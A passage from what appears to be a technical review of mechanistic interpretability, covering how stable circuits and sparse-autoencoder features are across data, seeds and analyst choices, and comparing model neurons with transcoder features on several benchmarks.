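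Doubts about the repeatability of circuits began when Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend on small details of the ablation. They concluded, according to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), that these scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Later researchers asked whether the circuit itself would change.

### New prompts, new edges

To compare two circuits, researchers usually divide the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

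$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the Jaccard index. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 edges have 140 distinct edges in total, so $J = 60/140 = 0.43$.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's patching effect varies from prompt to prompt, and most algorithms average it over a dataset and keep the edges with the largest averages. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean for exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP). When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a typical error of 10 per cent, which is enough to reorder edges close to the cut-off.

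To see how this affects circuits, they drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and ran the whole circuit search on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

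| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, paraphrasing seems to do less harm than resampling. This may be because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the rows average over different tasks.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. When the task was to complete a year with a later one, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for a Llama model, with only about three edges in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so their scores were no basis for preferring either. The results on the indirect-object task are harder to interpret because those circuits, which had only 3 to 12 edges, explained the model poorly, disagreeing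 with it on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They acknowledge that the index weights all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by unimportant edges that vary between resamples.

### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu and colleagues trace part of the variation under resampling to the equal weight that EAP-IG gives to every gradient along its path. Suppose the metric is $a^2 + b$, and as the input moves from the partner prompt ($t = 0$) to the original ($t = 1$), the activations follow $a = t^3$ and $b = 0.8t$. Patching $a$ would change the metric by 1 and patching $b$ would change it by 0.8, so $a$ matters more. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in $a$ by the average slope:

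$$1 \times \int_0^1 2t^3\,dt = 0.5$$

It gives $b$ the correct score of 0.8, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. Conductance, which follows how $a$ actually changes, gives $a$ the correct score of $\int_0^1 2a\,da = 1$.

To test conductance-based EAP (CEAP), the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. A better scoring method can therefore reduce some of the instability.

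Rephrasing is a harder problem. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely at all between groups. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs when the researchers patched it on another. The paraphrasing result of 0.80 looks much better, possibly because it compares averages over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

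They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. They also tested Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, whose sparsity might have forced them to reuse one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the overlap may only mean that the same few components were used for more tasks.

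A circuit's faithfulness score can also vary widely between single prompts. On one agreement prompt, the score differed from its ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges, and by about 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values usually come from dividing by a very small number. For example, if switching from the partner prompt to the original changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the gap is only 0.20. If the changes are 0.80 and 0.50, the score is 0.63, which is much closer to 1, but the gap is larger, at 0.30. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this variation largely benign, although it makes scores on individual prompts hard to compare.

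### The analyst's choices

Two researchers with the same model and task may also make different but reasonable choices. Mahale tested the consequences of such choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using a preregistered analysis plan. The study varied the objective for finding edges, the type of ablation, the partner prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the random sample of prompts. Every setting came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's rules.

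A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components took part. Companies might file such statements under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent.

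Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 per cent of the time for discovered circuits and 42 per cent for random ones, so the search found something more stable than chance. When size was not controlled, the statements differed more often for discovered circuits (73 per cent) than for random ones (68 per cent).

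The advantage over random circuits comes only from circuits of 200 edges or fewer. At 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits gave more consistent statements than the discovered ones. Their consistency doesn't make them better explanations, because a large random sample of edges touches nearly every component and so produces nearly the same statement every time.

Mahale also checked whether circuits with different edges succeeded on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. But circuits can agree often by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 90 per cent of prompts, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 82 per cent ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that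 the circuits were not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Different edges that do the same job

Makou and colleagues changed much less and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used one algorithm, ACDC, with fixed settings for each model, and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt contained five tokens followed by a target, then ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, and the model had to repeat the target. They tested four frequency bands and a mixed control, running each three times on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Every one did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

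In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands, so nearly all the variation appeared even when the band stayed the same. This variation had little effect on performance. On average, a circuit was 99 to 102 per cent as accurate on prompts from another run of the same band as on its own prompts.

To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. Edges specific to rare words should help much more on rare words than on common ones. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain was 97 per cent of the first, and this ratio was at least 81 per cent in every model. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, it was 94 to 99 per cent.

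The edges common to all conditions were not enough on their own, recovering only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. Adding either the edges found in one band or those found in at least three of the five conditions made up most of the difference, while adding random edges barely helped. Apparently, several sets of edges can complete the same core. The researchers recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

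Earlier work could have missed this because many studies keep all the outputs of each chosen component, even if the search selected only one. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete set of edges could look nearly sufficient.

Differences in circuit quality partly explain the disagreement with Mahale. In every Pythia model except the smallest, all circuits kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51 per cent, close to guessing between two names. Circuits with accuracy near chance cannot agree much beyond chance. Low accuracy is only part of the explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuits with 95 per cent accuracy.

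Makou and colleagues cite similar evidence, with pairs of circuits agreeing on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts in the four larger models. But the circuits were 88 to 96 per cent accurate, so unrelated errors alone would produce agreement of about 79 to 92 per cent. Neither study shows that different circuits fail on the same prompts. The stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that edges found in one condition help in all the others, and that the test gave a very different result in models trained to use separate routes, where the ratio between the two improvements was about −0.06.

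This also weakens the conclusion that different templates use different mechanisms, because the evidence for it is mostly low overlap. There is better evidence in one case, where a circuit pushes the verb the wrong way on another prompt.

### Certified circuits

Another response to instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any search algorithm:

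1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on what is left.
3. Repeat with new random deletions, 1,000 times in their experiments.
4. Include a component if its estimated selection rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if its rejection rate is, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided components stay out of the circuit.

Suppose someone then edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the edit makes no difference to what the search receives. The edit can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. If the rate starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives the number of edits the guarantee covers:

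$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives $\lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$ edit. Deleting more examples raises this number but leaves the search with less data. The selection rate is guaranteed to stay above one half, but not above $\tau$, so a new run on the edited dataset could still leave the component undecided.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG reached its best accuracy with 30 per cent of the edges, and the certified version reached the same accuracy with 13 per cent. On new prompts from a harder version of the task, certification raised the best accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent. In an image classifier, the undecided neurons for "digital watch" mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches.

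The guarantee covers only edits to the list of examples, not a different ablation, metric or search algorithm. It also doesn't require the circuit to be faithful. An algorithm that returned the same edges for any data would be perfectly stable. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network only 7 per cent, so the circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour on those images. The test also used each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that gave the same answer for every image could have scored 100 per cent. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

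### Features that depend on the seed

Surrogates have a similar problem before anyone traces a circuit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

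Two SAEs trained on one MLP layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each with about 33,000 features, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Earlier studies had found more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust to the seed, though it tested only two. Other work on GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger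 dictionaries reduced it, which casts some doubt on the hope that larger SAEs will gradually find all of a model's true features.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, so a researcher with only that SAE would have had no node for those country names. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

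A difference between features may still be only a difference in description. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The two sets span the same space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other is $2/3$, so no feature passes the threshold of 0.7.

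In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Unstable features, those unlikely to reappear individually, were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. They mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Combining distinct features from several seeds produced more stable SAEs that explained about as much of the variance.

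This makes seed dependence less of a concern for a circuit built mainly from stable features, but the usual scores don't show which features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible. The same question applies to transcoders, although the features that recur across seeds are mostly the model's own neurons.

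### SAEs on random transformers

A network with random weights is a stricter control because it has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers and found that automated interpretability scores were often similar to those for trained models.

The activations of a random transformer still depend on which tokens are in the real text it receives, so an SAE trained on them can learn a feature that responds to a particular word. A description of that feature can be accurate, but the feature reflects a pattern in the text that remains after the random calculation rather than something the network learned to use. A high readability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs in an explanation of a trained model.

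Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite the control's results. Interventions can provide evidence unavailable from readability scores, because a random network has no useful behaviour to change.

### Noise, redescription or redundancy

Unstable results can come from a noisy method, from several equally good descriptions of one computation, or from real redundancy in the model. Noise should shrink with more prompts, more exact patching or longer training. If the differences remain, researchers could take two explanations, A and B, and remove from the intact model only the parts that differ. The following invented figures show how much a logit difference of 4.0 might fall in each case:

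| Cause of the difference | Remove A's part | Remove B's part | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two descriptions of one computation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Redundant routes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Removing edges that were selected by chance has little effect, even when they are removed together. If A and B describe the same computation, removing either part does the damage, and then removing the other adds almost nothing. Redundant routes behave like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. For SAEs, the test would remove the subspaces covered by the unmatched features, since removing single features could miss what the two dictionaries have in common.

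Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support the claims that the search is noisy and that several adequate circuits exist, but that only ablating several circuits could show whether the model itself has independent routes. When they removed each whole circuit separately, accuracy fell below 0.5%. This rules out a complete backup route outside the circuit, but it doesn't settle whether the parts that vary between circuits are redundant, because every removal also took out the common core.

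Removing two varying parts might not be enough to distinguish alternative routes from noise either. If the model had a third route, the behaviour would survive and the result would look like noise. A convincing test would therefore have to remove the varying parts from many runs at once.

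## Neurons and learned features compared on the same models

Surrogates take effort to train, and their features depend partly on random starting weights, so they are worth training only if they explain a model better than its own neurons do. Transcoders easily outperformed neurons in *Circuit Tracing*, but the gap has been much smaller in later comparisons.

### Thresholded neurons

Only a few of a transcoder's features are active on each token, while many of a model's neurons are at least slightly active. To make the two comparable, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a cut-off to zero. They tried a range of cut-offs, because a higher one leaves fewer neurons active but makes the output less accurate. Cross-layer transcoders did best on every measure of reconstruction and readability, followed by per-layer transcoders. Both did much better than neurons at any cut-off.

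They also built attribution graphs from neurons, using the cut-off at which neurons were about as readable as the features of their smallest transcoders. They say the rest of their method would still give useful insights with neurons as the nodes.

Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which would keep the gradient-based tracing and replace the transcoder features with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did trace graphs through neurons, but only through those above the cut-off, which selects neurons by the size of their activation instead of their effect. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 and adds 0.01 to the logit difference per unit, while neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and adds 2 per unit. Setting the cut-off at 1 would keep A, which contributes 0.05, and delete B, which contributes 1.0.

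Using a single cut-off for the whole model, as *Circuit Tracing* seems to have done, can cause another problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cut-off needed to keep a fixed number of neurons in each layer. In Qwen 3 it rose about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a cut-off suited to the late layers would delete nearly all the neurons in the early ones. They recommend keeping the 64 or so most active neurons in each layer instead.

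### The subject-verb agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on the sentences that Marks and colleagues had used for their sparse feature circuits:

| Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

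For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They scored every node, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average values. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Each SAE had eight features for every dimension of the vectors it described.

When nodes were scored with integrated gradients, taking neurons before the down-projection made their circuits about 100 times smaller. This removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features, though the features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Switching to RelP, which uses gradients from a simplified copy of the model, closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores. RelP also took less compute, with one backward pass where integrated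 gradients used ten.

The change of method may have helped neurons more than features. RelP only slightly improved the circuits built from SAEs on the MLP output, and it didn't improve those built from SAEs on the residual stream. If it ranks neurons better than features, a better ranking of features might make the SAE circuits smaller too. But the SAE circuits were allowed to include error nodes, which gave features the same unfair advantage as in Marks and colleagues' comparison. Neurons still matched them.

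Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients and RelP to repeat the comparison without partner prompts, as a researcher would have to do with ordinary text. Neurons before the down-projection again gave the smallest circuits, whether the researchers replaced the remaining activations with averages or zeros. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the neurons came close to the SAE features but did not clearly match them, and a wider SAE made little difference.

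### Small circuits that are still hard to read

Two circuits of the same size may not be equally easy to understand. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for predicting the verb after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, "secretaries", middle-layer neurons represented whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last noun, "cars", where the model predicts the verb, neurons in the final layers represented whether the verb was singular or plural.

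Some of these neurons have a clear meaning, such as one in layer 17 that is positive on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to describe, such as one in layer 30 that is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. The automatic descriptions were often worse than the researchers' own. The description for the positive side of the layer-17 neuron began "words indicating qualities or categories", which doesn't mention plurals. So although the benchmark shows that neurons can make circuits as small as those made of SAE features, it doesn't show that people could read them as easily.

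The number of edges adds to the difficulty. Among the 1,000 neurons that Arora and colleagues kept for this step, about 100,000 of RelP's edges preserved over 80 per cent of the behaviour, and RelP did better than integrated gradients at every size. The paper describes these edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20 per cent of its limit of 500,000 candidates. That limit is right, because 1,000 neurons form $1000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs, so either the percentage or the number of edges is wrong by a factor of two. Even if the correct number is 50,000, that is too many edges to read in a diagram.

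Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. They also say their code uses the hardware inefficiently because it computes gradients one after another, although it saves memory by not loading SAEs.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

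If neurons work this well, what does a transcoder learn that they don't already provide? Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that were close copies of single neurons.

Their definition depends on the gated MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, where a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, with $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so $a \approx gu$ and

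$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

The neuron is most sensitive to the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $g$ and $u$ are both 3, and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3. A strongly active neuron therefore acts as one of two detectors, depending on the sign of its activation, whose outputs point in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two detectors as separate units.

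A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with the corresponding weights of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a separate cluster, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary.

The paper examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features usually made up a small part of the dictionary, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations. With the stricter cut-off and an average over the second half of each model, their share ranged from 14 to 59 per cent across the 13 transcoders and exceeded half in seven. The paper's statement that neuron features account for over half of activations in late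 layers is therefore true of many transcoders but not all.

Neuron features also appear in circuits. In attribution graphs for up to 200 prompts per transcoder, they made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder, where they made up about 38 per cent. In the first third they never exceeded 33 per cent, and their share fell when the researchers pruned the graphs more heavily.

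In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only when its neuron was, and about a third as often. This could make the feature easier to interpret than the neuron, since a neuron's weaker activations tend to be harder to explain.

### Comparing the Jacobians

Olah's toy transcoder gave the right output for a memorised input, but its Jacobian was wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same idea to check real transcoders. At a given token, the two Jacobians are

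$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^\top \qquad J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{i} d_i\, (\nabla_x a_i)^\top$$

where $d_f$ and $e_f$ are a feature's decoder and encoder vectors, and $d_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes. To compare them, the researchers treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity. For the two matrices in Olah's example, the similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) = 0.58$.

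In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder scored only about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and its other features together scored about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of the six Gemma transcoders tested, except in the last few layers, where the other features contributed more.

A score of 0.3 is less bad than it looks, because a sum over about 50 features can't reproduce a matrix built from 10,240 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest score that any matrix of the same rank could reach. Keeping only the most active neurons, as many as there were features, came close to that limit and in late layers scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

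The test favours neurons because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so keeping the most active ones keeps exact terms of that sum. Even so, a feature that correctly summarised the combined effect of several neurons should also match part of the Jacobian, and the other features matched very little of it. The Jacobian at a single point can't show whether the transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this.

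They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the worry that such features skip steps in the original model, but it would also be expected of features designed to combine several layers.

### Which features recur

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random starting weights learn many different features. To see which transcoder features are stable, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start. Each transcoder had 64 features active on each token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

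| Features in transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Around nine in ten neuron features recurred at every size. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, to about 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when each sign is counted separately. The recurring features accounted for 30 per cent of activations in the smallest transcoder and 14 per cent in the largest, and the rest came from features with no close match in the other run.

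Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for another kind of transcoder contradict the claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. A transcoder with 262,000 features and the JumpReLU activation function had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. This matters because *Circuit Tracing* and the public Gemma transcoders also use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not establish what the other recurring features represent.

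Some features may be unstable because training barely changes them. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons still had a typical cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had moved far from their starting directions.

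A related experiment suggests that features can score well on automated interpretability even when their directions are barely learned. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose encoders or decoders were frozen at random values or kept close to them, while the rest of each SAE was trained. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE could still adapt, so the result doesn't mean that training is useless. SAEs trained on random transformers had already raised doubts about readability scores, and this result adds to them.

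### Replacing the MLP with its most active neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. Without any training, the replacement model performed badly. In Gemma 3 4B, its unexplained variance was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output, and its predictions had a high KL divergence from the original model's. This agrees with *Circuit Tracing*.

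They then trained a matrix for each layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_{\text{pruned}} + b$$

With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, and the same happened in other models. The unexplained variance remained higher.

The two measures can disagree because later layers may not use much of an MLP's output. Suppose the output varies along two perpendicular directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller one. A surrogate that captures only the larger direction leaves 9 per cent of the variance unexplained but destroys the behaviour, while one that captures only the smaller direction leaves 91 per cent unexplained and preserves the behaviour perfectly. Shi and colleagues give an example from a real model, in which an SAE used 593 features for the highest-variance direction, although changing that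 direction had no effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting behaviour. But their comparison of KL divergence isn't quite fair. They trained the correction for neurons partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction, which may partly explain why neurons did better.

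The correction also makes the neurons partly a surrogate. Its matrix has about 6.6 million learned entries per layer for a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, and it changes the direction in which every neuron writes. The nodes are still the model's own neurons, but they no longer affect later layers as they do in the original model. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by testing their circuits in the original model.

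### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders have a clear advantage in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers for the single neuron or feature that best detected each pair. Each test also included examples with only one of the two words.

To check whether the chosen unit represented the phrase, the researchers looked at the text on which it was most active. That text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and in none for neurons. Neurons could still separate the examples well, so a high detection score doesn't mean that a neuron represents the phrase. It may be moderately active on "social security" and much more active on something unrelated.

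This advantage depends on the transcoder's training. Matryoshka training encourages a transcoder to learn broad and narrow features together. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder passed the same check for 21.7 per cent of phrases, an ordinary TopK transcoder for 2.6 per cent, and neurons for 0.6 per cent. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller networks and uses a few on each token. The neurons in those networks passed for 20.1 per cent of phrases.

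Transcoder features are also easier to interpret than neurons at moderate levels of activation. In one test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new passage came from. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages were those on which the units were most active, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activation. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for a prompt that activates the neuron only moderately.

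In a smaller case study, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active during the translation, and each also responds to unrelated things. A transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, though they aren't certain that the model itself uses such combinations.

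The Gemma transcoders, but not the TopK transcoders, also had higher replacement scores than neurons on 30 prompts when 10 to 100 units were active per token. A higher score means that less of the influence in the graph comes from errors. The score doesn't measure whether a transcoder uses the model's own mechanism, so it can favour a transcoder with a poorly matched Jacobian.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

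*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. On the second problem, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's hidden vectors, while a method trained on labelled examples did best. The result is unfavourable to SAEs because ordinary dimensions are usually a weaker baseline than neurons before the down-projection.

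For circuits, the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, so this part of the benchmark compares search algorithms and not neurons with features. One of its scores measures how far circuits of every size are from perfect faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $F(C_k)$ is the faithfulness score of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. A lower result is better. If a method's circuits scored 0 when they kept less than 10 per cent of the edges and 1 when they kept more, the result would be 0.1.

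RelP's tie with edge attribution patching, mentioned earlier, came from this test, where both averaged 0.08 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.74 for random circuits. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but it was best or joint best on only three of the five tasks. On the easier of two sets of science questions it scored 0.15, worse than the 0.11 of two other methods.

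### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which neurons were used and how they were ranked. Marks and colleagues included coordinates after the down-projection, and *Circuit Tracing* deleted neurons with low activations before tracing. Arora and colleagues used better coordinates and a better ranking, so the poor results for neurons in the first two studies are partly due to their methods.

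How neurons compare with transcoder features also depends on the layer. Transcoder features resemble neurons mostly in later layers, and transcoders show their clearest advantage on phrases detected in the first six layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy. A study of one late layer can avoid the early layers, where neurons do worst, but a study of the whole model has to include them.

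The tasks differ in a similar way. Nearly every English sentence requires tracking grammatical number, so it would make sense for a model to dedicate neurons to it. Phrases such as "social security" are rare by comparison, and there are far too many for each to have its own neuron. A transcoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons, so it can give such phrases their own features.

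Even similar tests can give opposite results. On 113 tasks such as recognising sentiment, toxicity or a programming language, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature in all eight models they tested. But Shi and colleagues report that *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, found that SAEs beat neurons on a similar test. The studies used different tasks, and the first tested transcoders rather than SAEs. Shi and colleagues also describe an audit that found the 113-task version more reliable for telling SAEs apart. Neither test shows whether the model uses what a neuron or feature detects, so the results don't establish whether neurons or features make better circuits.

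A more direct comparison would trace neurons with RelP and features through a good transcoder in the same model, then test both circuits in the original model and ask people to interpret them. Arora and colleagues compared the sizes of circuits but not how easily people could read them. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated tests to compare readability, and most of their detailed results come from one late layer of Gemma 3 4B.

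## The same behaviour explained both ways

Researchers have explained a few behaviours by more than one method, so the explanations can be compared step by step. In some cases the two explanations describe different models, so a disagreement could reflect a difference between the models. In others they describe the same model, and sometimes the same layer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

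In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph, the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing a Texas feature with a California one changed the answer to "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced the answer through its neurons.

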